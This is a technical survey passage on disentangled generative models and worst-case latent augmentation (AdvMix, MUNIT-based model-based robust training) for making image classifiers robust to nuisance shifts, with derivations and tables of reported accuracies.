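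Recent theorems weaken the requirement that latent factors be statistically independent, which photographs rarely meet. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) allows the factors to depend on one another if each domain rescales them and the rescalings are diverse enough. It recovers them up to order, scale and sign, but only when the observations are linear mixtures of the factors, which images are not. For nonlinear generators, Timilsina and colleagues prove in *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) that several domains can identify content and style without statistical independence, provided the distribution of styles differs enough between at least two of them. Earlier results, including a 2024 one by Timilsina and others, required it. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) guarantees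 less, since each recovered factor may still contain some of the factors most closely linked to it. If the object and its background are linked in this way, editing the recovered background code could still change the object.

Paired images give more direct information. If two photographs differ only in lighting, z₁ is the same in both, but u₁ and u₂ both differ. A model that must represent the difference by changing one number therefore cannot use the rotated code. Träuble and colleagues use a method that encodes both images, finds the numbers that hardly differ, and replaces them in both codes with a shared value, so that only the remaining numbers can represent the difference. The supervision is weak because nobody has to name the factor that changed. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that training can isolate the content as a block when the second image is an artificially altered copy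 of the first. Isolating the block is enough for changing a nuisance code safely, but *Variance Fingerprints* (2026) goes further and identifies individual content factors through the design of the alterations, under Gaussian assumptions.

Separating content from style does not always require paired images. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026), a tutorial, describes results that rely on matching whole distributions across domains instead of individual images. One of these results, by Shrestha and Fu, does not require the developer to know the dimensions of the content and style codes, if the learned code is sparse.

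Another possibility is to restrict the generator. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) assumes that different latent coordinates change the image in perpendicular directions. If the factors are also independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, images alone are enough to identify them. For example, two independent factors spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation stands the square on its corner. When one rotated coordinate is near its maximum, the other has to be near zero, so the rotated coordinates are not independent. A function that mixes the factors without changing their distribution has to bend the square, which the assumption about perpendicular directions rules out.

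This is better read as an assumption consistent with the impossibility result than as the direct challenge the paper presents, since Locatello and colleagues ruled out identification only for arbitrary generators. The example with two Gaussians remains unsolvable, and it is doubtful that a smile and a change of lighting, which alter many of the same pixels, affect a photograph in perpendicular directions.

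All these results concern an ideal model that reproduces the data distribution exactly and satisfies the theorem's assumptions. They are most useful to someone training a new generator on several domains or on paired data. They give no guarantee for a downloaded GAN that was trained on one unlabelled collection of photographs.

### Correlated factors

Generated images help most when a nuisance factor correlates with the label in the classifier's training data. If the generator learned from the same data, that correlation also makes the two harder to separate in its latent space.

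The clean set of coloured digits, in which 90% of zeros are red and 90% of ones are green, shows the difficulty. A disentangled generator, with independent codes for digit and colour, would make a red one 25% of the time, but red ones are only 5% of the data, so it fits badly. A generator with one code for the digit and another for whether the colour matches the digit could fit exactly, because 90% of zeros and 90% of ones match, which makes the two codes independent. This generator is entangled by the strict definition, since changing its digit code also changes the colour. But changing its match code alters only the colour, which is all that a robustness method needs. A generator with codes for colour and match fits the data equally well, but changing its match code while the colour code is fixed turns a red zero into a red one, which makes the label wrong. It is impossible to tell from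 the images which of these two generators training has produced.

Träuble and colleagues proved a general version for continuous factors. If a model draws its latent numbers independently but the true factors are correlated, it can fit the data perfectly only if its code is entangled. They then trained 4,260 models to measure the effect. In one dataset, coloured 3D objects in a simple room, they tied the object's size to the angle of view, with a random deviation σ given as a fraction of the factor's range, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. An entanglement score for this pair rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.13 at σ = 0.7, 0.26 at σ = 0.4 and 0.38 at σ = 0.2, the strongest correlation tested. The median for all other pairs stayed at 0.08 to 0.09. In a typical strongly correlated model, one latent number tracked size and angle rising together, and another tracked departures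 from that shared trend. The effect was much smaller elsewhere. In a dataset of flat shapes, tying orientation to horizontal position raised the score from 0.11 to 0.17.

A little extra information fixed most of the problem. Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear regression to predict the true size and angle from the two mixed numbers. With 100 labelled images, under 0.02% of the dataset, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and with 10,000 it fell only to 0.15. The regression failed in some cases, such as when a factor had no natural order. Training on pairs of images that differ in one factor worked better and often gave perfect DCI scores, even though the factors were still correlated across the pairs.

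The proof applies only to models whose latent variables are independent and have a fixed distribution, so it does not rule out a disentangled w in StyleGAN. In practice, though, editing one attribute in w still changes some attributes correlated with it.

### Separated encoders under distribution shift

Locatello and colleagues found that higher disentanglement did not reliably help predictors learn from fewer labels, which they measured by dividing each predictor's accuracy after 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000. They warn that few of their models were well disentangled. The result is therefore weak evidence against the claim that an encoder that separates the factors makes a predictor's task easier by letting it use the numbers it needs and ignore the rest.

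Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) ran a better test in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*. They rendered a million images of a robot finger and a cube, varying seven factors such as joint angles and the cube's position and colour. They trained 1,080 VAEs on these images. Those trained on pairs of images that differed in one factor became highly disentangled, and 29% of those had a DCI score above 99%. They then trained predictors to recover the factors from the latent codes and tested them on cube colours absent from the predictors' training data.

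When the encoder's training images included those colours, more disentangled codes gave lower errors. The relation was strong for predictors built from decision trees, which use one number of the code at a time, and mild for small neural networks, which can undo some of the mixing between factors. The relation was weaker when the colours were also missing from the encoder's training images, and minor at best on photographs of the real robot. Adding noise to the encoder's training images helped significantly in these harder cases.

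The benefit disappeared in a more demanding task. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) trained 11,520 control policies on top of 240 VAE encoders for the same robot. The policies learned by trial and reward to touch the cube or push it to a target. For touching, disentanglement correlated weakly with success on colours from the encoder's training data. But disentangled codes also tended to be more informative, meaning that a small network could recover the factors from them more accurately. Among equally informative encoders, the correlation vanished. The policies still handled some large shifts well. When a sphere in familiar colours replaced the cube, every policy came within 5 cm of it on average. The best predictor of a policy's success under a shift was how accurately a simple model could recover the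 factors from the same encoder's codes under a similar shift.

Encoders also fail on new combinations of familiar factors. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) trained several hundred VAEs and found that classifiers using their codes often did no better than chance at recognising unseen combinations of shape and size. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) removed squares from the right half of the training images, but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right. Highly disentangled models then encoded a square on the right as if it were closer to something they had already seen. Encoders trained directly on the correct factor values, which forces them to separate the factors, failed in the same way.

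The first claim therefore holds only in part. A disentangled encoder helps some predictors handle shifts covered by the encoder's own training data, but offers little protection against other shifts.

### Separated generators and new combinations

If n̂ cannot change the content, the original label must still be correct for the generated image. A code that mixes the two can produce wrong labels as often as in the rotation example. But a correct code is useful only if the generator can also turn it into the right image, and breaking a spurious correlation requires combinations that are rare or absent in the training data, such as a cow on a beach.

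*The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) tested whether separation helps, using images of simple shapes. It compared VAEs that separated the factors to different degrees, and a decoder that was given the true factor values, a perfectly disentangled input. When the images withheld from training covered only one of the 243 combinations of ranges for the five factors, every model could reconstruct them. In the earlier *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018), a model reconstructed digits with unseen stroke widths, but the paper did not compare different degrees of disentanglement, so Montero and colleagues argue that an entangled model might have done as well.

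When they withheld every square in the right half of the picture, all the models failed, including the decoder with perfect inputs. Entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place. More disentangled models drew a clear but wrong shape, usually the most similar one in that position in the training data. The second failure is worse for generated training data, because a realistic ellipse labelled "square" will pass a check for image quality.

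*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows how a decoder can fail to combine factors that it receives separately. The network was trained to draw one soft spot at a position (x, y), with x and y supplied through separate inputs. The training images covered every x and every y, but none had a spot in a central region. Given a position in that region, the network drew several spots, because it overlaid memorised training images that had the right x with others that had the right y. Its later layers had mixed the two coordinates again. Forcing the network to convert each coordinate into image space separately, or choosing training images to encourage this, made it compose new positions correctly from little data.

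Some new combinations are easier. Träuble and colleagues found that their model that mixed size and angle could still reconstruct large objects at angles where it had been trained only on small ones, by extending the pattern in its latent space. *Lost in Latent Space* suggests that some combinations succeed because the two factors affect different pixels. Models correctly combined floor and wall colours that had never appeared together in training, because floor and wall occupy different parts of the picture. Shape and position, however, jointly determine each pixel, so a model has to learn how they interact.

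This suggests that changing the background behind an object should be easier for a generator than changing the object's pose or lighting. Counterfactual generative networks use this difference by producing the object and background separately. However, the evidence comes from small models and artificial scenes, so the difference is worth testing for in a large generator but may not appear there.

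Some generators do benefit from separation. *Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022) trained models on 3D objects whose colour and shape always went together. Given an unseen pairing, the ordinary models usually got the colour right but often drew the shape that had accompanied it in training. A model trained to separate the two did better. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) reports success with networks that encode each object separately, after training without half the colours for one shape or half the rotations for another. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) notes that Montero and colleagues tested only unsupervised and object-based models. That paper and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) both describe the link between disentanglement and generalisation to new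 combinations as unsettled.

A pretrained generator can avoid the problem if its training data contain the combinations that the classifier's data lack. A set of millions of varied photographs, for example, may well include cows on beaches. This is a reason to train the generator on a broader dataset than the classifier. But inversion is most reliable when the two share their data, so a developer who wants to edit existing photographs has to balance broader coverage against more reliable inversion.

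None of these experiments involved training a classifier on the generated images, so they test the second claim, that separation helps, only indirectly. They support one precondition for it, that the label survives the edit, and show that separated codes alone do not ensure correct images. A direct test would vary how well a generator separates content from nuisance, hold its image quality and coverage fixed, and measure the accuracy of classifiers trained on its output. Gowal and colleagues come closer to this with AdvMix, which they also tried with a generator trained on biased data.

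## Training against the worst latent variation: adversarial mixing with StyleGAN

AdvMix, short for Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations, keeps the coarse StyleGAN styles of each training image and searches for the fine styles that the current classifier handles worst. The classifier then trains on the resulting image with the original label. Gowal and colleagues compare AdvMix with RandMix, which uses the same generator and split between coarse and fine styles but draws the fine styles at random, so any difference in results comes from the search.

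### How the search works

AdvMix minimises the average loss when each image has its worst nuisance code from a permitted set N. Gowal and colleagues call this average the semantic adversarial risk. The search for the worst code uses the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. This loss rises smoothly as p falls, from 0.11 at p = 0.9 to 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 2.30 at p = 0.1. The search can't use the error count because it jumps between 0 and 1 and gives no direction to follow.

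The set N needs limits, because an unrestricted search could reach codes that the generator renders badly. StyleGAN's random input z consists of d = 512 independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The most probable single point is z = 0, but random draws almost never land near it, because the space contains far more points at a distance than near the centre. The length of z averages about √512 ≈ 22.6, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. In training, the generator therefore receives codes almost exclusively from a thin shell, the typical set. Gowal and colleagues define N as the fine styles that come from codes in this shell,

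√d − δd^(1/4) ≤ ‖z‖ ≤ √d + δd^(1/4),

where δ is a small constant.

Searching over z itself would mean computing gradients through the mapping network, which they consider inefficient. They approximate the shell by drawing z at random, converting it to StyleGAN's intermediate code and searching only nearby. For each training image, the procedure is:

1. Retrieve the coarse styles c, which inversion has found beforehand.
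2. Draw a random z, pass it through the mapping network and take the fine styles as the starting point.
3. Generate the image, and compute the classifier's loss and its gradient with respect to the fine styles.
4. Move every number in the fine styles by 0.005 in the direction that raises the loss, then bring back any number that has moved more than 0.03 from its start.
5. Take seven such steps, then repeat from a new z, for five starts in all.
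6. Train on whichever image had the highest loss.

Seven steps of 0.005 are just enough to reach the limit of 0.03. The gradient steps therefore stay within a small box around each starting point, and the large differences between candidate images come from the random draws. For each training image, adversarial mixing generates about 40 images and computes 35 gradients, whereas RandMix generates one image and computes no gradient through the generator.

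### Mixing codes instead of pixels

Mixup, a common form of data augmentation, also combines two training examples A and B, but it averages their pixels and their labels:

x̃ = λx_A + (1 − λ)x_B and ỹ = λy_A + (1 − λ)y_B,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.7, a smiling face and a neutral one become a transparent overlay of two faces with the label "70% smiling". AdvMix and RandMix combine the codes instead:

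x̃ = g(c_A, n_B) and ỹ = y_A.

The result is a single face, A's features in B's colours, and it keeps A's label in full.

Gowal and colleagues illustrate the difference between AdvMix and mixup with points in a plane. The vertical coordinate is centred on 0 or 20 depending on the label, and the horizontal one on 0 or 10 regardless of the label, so the data form four clusters. AdvMix combines the content (vertical coordinate) of a point near (0, 0) with the nuisance (horizontal coordinate) of a point near (10, 20), which gives a point near (10, 0), inside an existing cluster. Mixup of the same two points with λ = 0.5 gives a point near (5, 10), where there are hardly any data. They acknowledge that the comparison favours AdvMix, because only AdvMix is given the information about which coordinate determines the label.

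They also avoid averaging two nuisance codes, since the average of two permitted codes may not be permitted. For example, the average of two independent draws of z has a length of about 16, far inside the shell at radius 22.6.

### Coloured digits and a biased generator

In Gowal and colleagues' version of the coloured digits, each digit from 0 to 9 has its own average colour in the training set, and the colours of individual images vary around it. In the test set, every digit can have any colour. They trained a separate StyleGAN on each training set, so the generator had no unbiased images to learn from. Both mixing methods beat ordinary training, mixup and pixel-based adversarial training at every level of bias. Pixel-based adversarial training did better than mixup because small pixel changes can shift a colour slightly.

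To separate the two mixing methods, they then made some colours rare in the generator's training data.

| Task | Generator's training data | RandMix | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten average colours, convolutional network | Unbiased | 99.11% | 99.19% |
| | Mostly zeros and ones | 98.87% | 99.07% |
| | Mostly zeros | 97.63% | 98.79% |
| Red, green and blue only, linear classifier | Unbiased | 88.55% | 85.07% |
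| | 99% red digits | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| | 99.9% red digits | 53.56% | 85.00% |

In the ten-colour task the gap stays small because every colour contains some red, green and blue, so a network trained on a few colours also learns something about the others. The three-colour task removes this overlap. A linear classifier has a separate weight for each colour channel of each pixel, so it learns nothing about green digits from red ones.

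If the generator reproduces the 99.9% share of red, RandMix makes one digit in a thousand green or blue. AdvMix probably avoids the collapse mainly because its gradient steps move red codes towards the other colours. Extra draws alone do not explain the result. Five random starts would include a green or blue digit for only 0.5% of training images, compared with 4.9% when the share of red is 99%, yet AdvMix scored 85% in both cases.

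With an unbiased generator, however, RandMix is 3.5 points ahead, which Gowal and colleagues attribute to the instability of adversarial training. The search therefore helps when a generator can produce an important variation but rarely does, and lowers accuracy when random draws already cover the variation well. A developer who knows which colours are rare could skip the search and draw those colours more often.

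### Smiles and other face attributes

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for forty attributes, such as smiling or wearing a hat. Gowal and colleagues trained classifiers for four of these attributes and named only smiling, because the others have sensitive connotations. They also measured accuracy under search. For each test image, they searched for a variant that the classifier gets wrong, using ten random starts, each followed by gradient steps, and counted the image as an error if they found one.

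| Training method | Attribute 1 | Smiling | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 | Smiling, under search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.49% | 90.22% | 83.52% | 78.05% | 18.60% |
| Pixel adversarial, bound 4 of 255 | 95.34% | 91.11% | 81.43% | 76.61% | 60.93% |
| Pixel adversarial, bound 8 of 255 | 95.22% | 89.29% | 79.46% | 74.39% | 56.19% |
| Mixup | 97.22% | 90.95% | 85.16% | 76.80% | 30.49% |
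| CutMix | 97.18% | 90.88% | 85.67% | 78.50% | 15.46% |
| RandMix | 96.70% | 90.36% | 84.49% | 76.41% | 23.51% |
| AdvMix | 97.56% | 92.29% | 85.65% | 79.47% | 74.55% |

AdvMix cut the error on smiles from 9.78% to 7.71%, the 21% reduction reported in the abstract. Its advantage over methods that need less computation is smaller. It beats mixup by 0.34 points on attribute 1 and ties with CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, on attribute 3. Gowal and colleagues write that pixel-based adversarial training consistently lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but in their results the weaker version of that training raised accuracy on smiles by 0.9 points. They give a single figure for each method, with no measure of variation across repeated runs.

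These results are weak evidence about robustness to distribution shift, because the test and training photographs come from the same collection. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the two sets differ slightly in fine style, but they infer this from AdvMix's success, which could also be due to reduced overfitting. AdvMix may also have benefited from extra data, since the published code refers to a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, a separate collection of faces from Flickr. Extra data can't fully explain the improvement, though, because RandMix used the same generator and gained only 0.14 points on smiles.

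The variations were also narrow. AdvMix changed only fine styles, and Gowal and colleagues then shrank every image to 64×64, which removes most fine texture, so the variation that reached the classifier was mainly in colour and lighting. The gain under search, from 18.60% to 74.55%, shows that the classifier learned to ignore such changes, but the test used the same generator and kind of search as the training.

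The paper's examples for smiling show a real shortcut in the fine style. Brighter skin and rosy cheeks led an ordinary classifier to label unsmiling faces as smiling, perhaps because people smile more often in flash photographs. For the three unnamed attributes, nobody outside the project can check that changing the fine style leaves the label correct. CelebA's attributes include lipstick, and Gowal and colleagues list make-up among the things their method changes. AdvMix could therefore train a lipstick detector on faces that have lost their lipstick but are still labelled "lipstick".

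### How the search multiplies wrong labels

Suppose that 5% of random fine styles change the true label. RandMix then mislabels 5% of its images. AdvMix draws five starting points for each image, and the probability that at least one of them changes the label is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.226.

If a good classifier gives 95% probability to the true class, its loss is 0.05 on a correctly labelled image and 3.0 on a mislabelled one, so the search will nearly always pick the mislabelled image. About 23% of the training images then have wrong labels, more than four times as many as with RandMix. The gradient steps can increase this share by pushing a correctly labelled starting point across the boundary.

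A more thorough search raises the share of wrong labels, to 40% with ten starts and 51% with fourteen. In a task with two equally common classes, where labels change equally often in both directions, 23% wrong labels mostly make the classifier less confident. Once the share passes 50%, training on the selected images pushes a correct classifier away from the right answer.

The same error distorts evaluation. With 5% leakage and ten starts, a perfect classifier would score only 60% under search, because the search would find a mislabelled variant for the other 40% of test images. AdvMix scored 47.95% under search on attribute 4, but it is impossible to tell how much of the shortfall is due to classifier errors rather than mislabelled variants.

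The theory of label noise supports this concern. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that altering an image introduces label noise whenever the change shifts the true label probabilities but training keeps the old label. Alterations that leave those probabilities unchanged add no noise. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, give conditions that separate helpful from harmful augmentation when labels are noisy. They conclude that augmenting data with noisy labels amplifies uncertainty in learning, both in ordinary training and in domain generalisation.

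### Later limits on the search

One way to keep the label correct is to stay close to the original image. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) search StyleGAN's whole intermediate code, without separating content from nuisance, but keep each number within 0.02 of its value for the original image. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the images produced by this kind of search as visually indistinguishable from the originals. Such small changes are unlikely to alter the label, but they also can't produce the new colour schemes that AdvMix gets from its random starts.

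Lin and colleagues tested the method on ten broad classes from ImageNet, after replacing each photograph with StyleGAN's reconstruction of it. A one-step search raised accuracy from 74.72% to 80.77%, while a stronger five-step search raised it only to 78.10%. Neither version gave meaningful protection against pixel noise. Accuracy under a 50-step pixel attack was at most 0.25%, compared with 38.88% for pixel-based adversarial training. Training on both latent and pixel changes gave 77.96% accuracy on unaltered images and 37.86% under the attack.

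In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) limit the number of steps instead. They object that AdvMix changes only fine styles and needs a code for every training image, which is impractical for large datasets. Their method starts from newly generated images, alters coarse and fine layers in small groups, and keeps an image only if it fools the classifier within ten steps. They argue that coarse changes do not alter the label, using gender as their example. That depends on the task, since StyleGAN's coarse layers also control eyeglasses, which could be the label being predicted. The short search is a more convincing safeguard against label changes.

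They checked the labels, which Gowal and colleagues did not report doing. Human raters judged 4,800 altered images of scenes, cars and cats, and their majority vote matched the intended label for 99.2% of them, and for 98.7% of those with altered styles. This check is especially useful because it covers images that the search had selected, where label leakage should be worst. Accuracy improved only slightly, from 88.9% to 89.5% on scenes and from 91.4% to 92.0% for a classifier of cars and cats trained on one photo collection and tested on ImageNet.

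Other methods search a network's weights instead of a latent code. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, take networks that normally reproduce or sharpen an image and adjust their weights until the output fools the classifier. They limit the change to each layer's weights to about 1.5% of the weights' overall size, and they tone down any output that differs too much in structure from the original. Their method doesn't need to separate content from nuisance. *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning* (2022) uses the full capacity of StyleGAN-XL, a larger version of StyleGAN, both to fool classifiers and to train them.

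Calian and colleagues' guarantee also requires full coverage and unchanged labels. They tested coverage by trying to reproduce 15 standard corruptions with two of their networks, which approximated most of them well but not snow or changes in brightness. On small images with these corruptions, the search cut the average error from 29.37% to 15.47%. Adding it to two existing methods that alter images at random cut the error only from 7.99% to 7.83%, although it helped more on ImageNet.

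*Adversarial Auto-Augment with Label Preservation* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) searches for an image as different as possible from the original, subject to the constraint that the classifier's prediction still preserves the label. The weakness is that this constraint relies on the classifier being trained. A classifier that recognises zeros by their red colour would treat a green zero as a change of label, so the constraint would discourage green zeros, which could correct the classifier's reliance on colour.

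More recent work searches over whole distributions of images. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) looks for the worst diffusion model weights that still fit the training data within a set tolerance. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, Wen and Yang (2026) develop a similar approach and report better out-of-distribution accuracy. This tolerance keeps images realistic, but a realistic image of the wrong class could also satisfy it unless the method applies the tolerance to each class separately.

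In *PAPT++*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) first generate 32 varied reference images for each class with Stable Diffusion. They then train a small adapter to produce images with a high classifier loss, with a penalty if the diffusion model gets worse at denoising each class's reference images. They alternate this step with classifier training for eight rounds, keeping real images in the training set throughout.

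Xu and colleagues tested their method on real differences between domains. For PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, they trained the classifier on one style and tested it on the other three. They did the same with VLCS, which combines four photo collections. They also used CLIP to check how many of the images generated for PACS showed the intended class.

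| Training images | Intended class, according to CLIP | Accuracy on PACS | Accuracy on VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated without worst-case search | 93.1% | 72.67% | 72.25% |
| Search without the reference penalty | 61.8% | 70.65% | 71.71% |
| Search with the reference penalty | 87.5% | 73.43% | 74.21% |

The unrestricted search did worse than no search on both benchmarks, as expected from the leakage calculation. CLIP may reject some unusual but correct pictures, so the true share of wrong labels could be lower than these figures. The restricted search did better, but most of the improvement over training on the source images alone, which gave 46.60% on PACS, came from the generated images themselves. The restricted search also lowered accuracy for four of the eight source domains, and nearly all of its gain on VLCS came from one domain, Caltech101, where accuracy rose from 62.68% to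 71.42%.

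## Learning a model of a known shift from unpaired images

AdvMix can vary only what StyleGAN's fine styles control, mainly colour and lighting. A developer who expects one particular shift, such as snow on traffic signs, can instead train a generative model to produce it. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey and colleagues do this with two sets of images, one for each condition. The images need no labels, and the sunny and snowy sets don't have to show the same signs.

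### What the model has to learn

Call the clear images domain A and the snowy ones domain B, with distributions P_A and P_B. Let the nuisance parameter δ follow a simple distribution P_Δ, such as a bell curve. The transformation model G should approximately satisfy

P_B = G # (P_A × P_Δ).

The right-hand side is a push-forward, the distribution of G(x, δ) when x is a random clear image and δ is drawn at random, independently of x. The condition therefore requires the generated images, as a collection, to look like the real snowy ones. Different values of δ should add different amounts of snow to the same clear photograph, from a dusting to a blizzard.

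A model can match the two collections and still make labels wrong. Suppose both domains contain equal numbers of stop signs and yield signs. A model that turns every clear stop sign into a snowy yield sign, and every clear yield sign into a snowy stop sign, satisfies the condition exactly but makes every label wrong. If the domains contain different mixes of signs, G has to make some labels wrong to satisfy the condition. For example, if stop signs make up 50% of A and 80% of B, G has to turn at least three in five yield signs into stop signs to reduce the share of yield signs from 50% to 20%. A developer should therefore collect two sets with similar mixes of classes, though this is hard to check without labels. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a dissertation with a chapter on this method, explicitly assumes that G preserves the label.

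### How MUNIT separates weather from content

For G, Robey and colleagues use MUNIT, a network that Huang, Liu and colleagues proposed in *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2018). MUNIT is based on the assumption that images from both domains have the same kind of content code, while each domain has its own kind of style code. Each domain has its own encoder, which splits an image into the two codes, and its own decoder, which turns them back into an image.

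The architecture favours this split. *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (2021) explains that the content encoder removes style by normalising its feature maps, and that the decoder puts a style back by rescaling and shifting them, as StyleGAN does in each layer. *Measuring the Biases and Effectiveness of Content-Style Disentanglement* (2020) adds that the style encoder pools its features over the whole image. The style code can therefore hold little information about where things are.

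Training combines four losses:

1. An image that passes through its own domain's encoder and decoder should come out unchanged.
2. If the snowy decoder combines a clear image's content code with a random snowy style, the snowy encoder should recover the same content code from the result.
3. The snowy encoder should also recover the random style.
4. A discriminator for each domain should be unable to tell translated images from real ones.

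The second, third and fourth losses also apply in the other direction, from snow to clear weather. The first has a weight of 10 and the others a weight of 1. After training, the transformation model is

G(x, δ) = Dec_B(content_A(x), δ),

where content_A extracts the content code of a clear image and Dec_B is the snowy decoder. This takes one pass through each network, so the method avoids the slow search for codes that AdvMix needs.

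The four losses don't rule out a model that swaps stop and yield signs. If the snowy decoder draws a yield sign from the code for a stop sign and vice versa, and the snowy encoder reverses the swap, all four losses can be as low as in a correct model. The architecture probably prevents this in practice, since the networks can copy a sign's outline much more easily than they can replace it with another. *Measuring the Biases and Effectiveness of Content-Style Disentanglement* likewise notes that MUNIT places no strict constraints on its codes and relies on biases in its design and training.

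Robey and colleagues represent δ with eight numbers for traffic signs and ImageNet and two for small images of digits, and they restrict each number to between −1 and 1. But MUNIT draws the numbers in its style codes from a standard normal distribution during training, and only about 5% of eight-number codes fall entirely within those limits. The classifier therefore never trains on many of the more unusual styles that MUNIT has learned. Robey and colleagues leave other limits to future work.

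### Three ways to train on the generated images

With G fixed, Robey and colleagues approximate the worst-case objective in three ways. Model-based robust training (MRT) relies on random draws. For each batch of labelled images, it does the following:

1. Draw a random δ for every image and generate the altered batch.
2. Add up the classifier's losses on the altered images.
3. Repeat this k times and keep the draws with the highest total.
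4. Update the classifier on the altered images it kept and on the originals, with equal weight.

Model-based adversarial training (MAT) replaces the random draws with gradient ascent. It starts every δ at zero and takes k steps of

δ ← Π[δ + α∇_δ loss(G(x, δ), y)],

where α is the step size and Π moves δ back within its limits. The update of the classifier is the same as in MRT. MAT requires a differentiable G, whereas the other two methods only need its output.

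Model-based data augmentation (MDA) draws k random values of δ for each image, without any search, and trains on all k altered images together with the original. Most experiments use k = 10 for MRT and MAT and k = 3 for MDA.

The MRT paper describes choosing the worst draw for each image, but its pseudocode chooses the worst of k whole batches, which is a less thorough search. If an image's loss is normally distributed over random draws of δ, with standard deviation σ, the worst of ten draws for that image is about 1.5σ above average. The average loss of a batch of 64 images has a standard deviation of only σ/8, so the worst of ten batches is about 0.19σ above average. MRT is therefore close to random sampling. Choosing whole batches also limits label leakage. With the 5% leakage from the AdvMix example, the worst of ten batches would have about 10% wrong labels, compared with 40% when choosing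 the worst of ten draws for each image.

Robey and colleagues varied k on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, for a shift from low to high brightness, and the effect is consistent with this interpretation.

| k | MRT | MAT | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| 10 | 82.6% | 75.7% | 81.1% |
| 20 | 83.2% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| 50 | 82.5% | 76.3% | 79.7% |

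More draws improve MRT by at most two points, and more gradient steps make MAT worse. Differences this small are hard to interpret, because the same paper elsewhere reports different results on a shift with the same name (70.9% for MRT and 52.2% for MAT, both with k = 10) and does not explain the discrepancy.

In his dissertation, Robey reports that MRT with k = 1, which is plain random sampling, often does at least as well as MRT with k = 10. On a shift from bright to dark house numbers, for example, MRT scored 68.2% with k = 1 and 66.5% with k = 10, while ordinary training scored 33.3%. He suggests that varied images may help more than difficult ones. He attributes MAT's weaker results to its search staying close to each training image, whereas random draws cover the whole range of δ. MAT can also be unstable. With one classifier architecture, it scored 32.1%, while ordinary training scored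 59.6%.

No method is best on every shift, though. When Robey and colleagues trained on dark photographs of German traffic signs and tested on bright ones, MAT reached 64.8% accuracy, compared with 50.4% for MRT and 48.3% for MDA.

### From mild to severe weather

Images of light snow are often easier to collect than images of a blizzard. To test whether a model of mild weather helps in severe weather, Robey and colleagues used CURE-TSR, a set of traffic-sign images with artificial corruptions rated from 0 (none) to 5. They trained G on unlabelled images at levels 0 and 2, then used MRT to train classifiers on labelled images at level 0. For comparison, they trained one classifier with ordinary training and another with pixel-based adversarial training, giving both labelled images at levels 0 and 2.

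| Corruption | Ordinary, level 3 | MRT, level 3 | Ordinary, level 5 | Pixel adversarial, level 5 | MRT, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 86.5% | 88.0% | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 55.2% | 83.9% | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Decolorisation | 87.9% | 90.5% | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 72.7% | 80.7% | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

MRT did better at level 5 on all four corruptions, although it had fewer labels and G had no images above level 2. One likely reason is that G gives the classifier many versions of each sign, while ordinary training uses each corrupted image unchanged.

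In the dissertation's more even comparison, every classifier trains on labelled images at levels 0 and 1, and G learns from the same two levels. In heavy snow (level 5), accuracy rises from 52.8% with ordinary training to 68.4% with MRT. It rises from 69.5% to 80.6% for decolorisation and from 51.2% to 60.4% for haze, but only from 80.4% to 81.6% for rain. The benefit shrinks in milder conditions, and MRT can do worse than ordinary training, as with decolorisation at level 2, where it scores 85.0% compared with 88.4%.

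### New classes and a broken baseline

A transformation model would be more useful if it also worked on objects absent from its training images. Robey and colleagues tested this with ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted ImageNet images. For each corruption, they trained G on clean and corrupted images of ten ImageNet classes. They trained classifiers on clean images of 50 other classes and tested them on corrupted images of the same 50 classes. They compared MDA with ordinary training and with AugMix, which trains on images altered by random mixtures of simple operations.

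| Corruption | Ordinary | AugMix | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20.9% | 1.10% | 31.1% |
| Contrast | 41.1% | 0.72% | 50.0% |
| Brightness | 26.9% | 0.56% | 53.0% |
| Fog | 8.7% | 29.1% | 24.6% |
| Frost | 16.3% | 29.5% | 36.0% |

Compared with ordinary training, MDA gains between 9 and 26 points, so a model of snow or fog does carry over to new classes.

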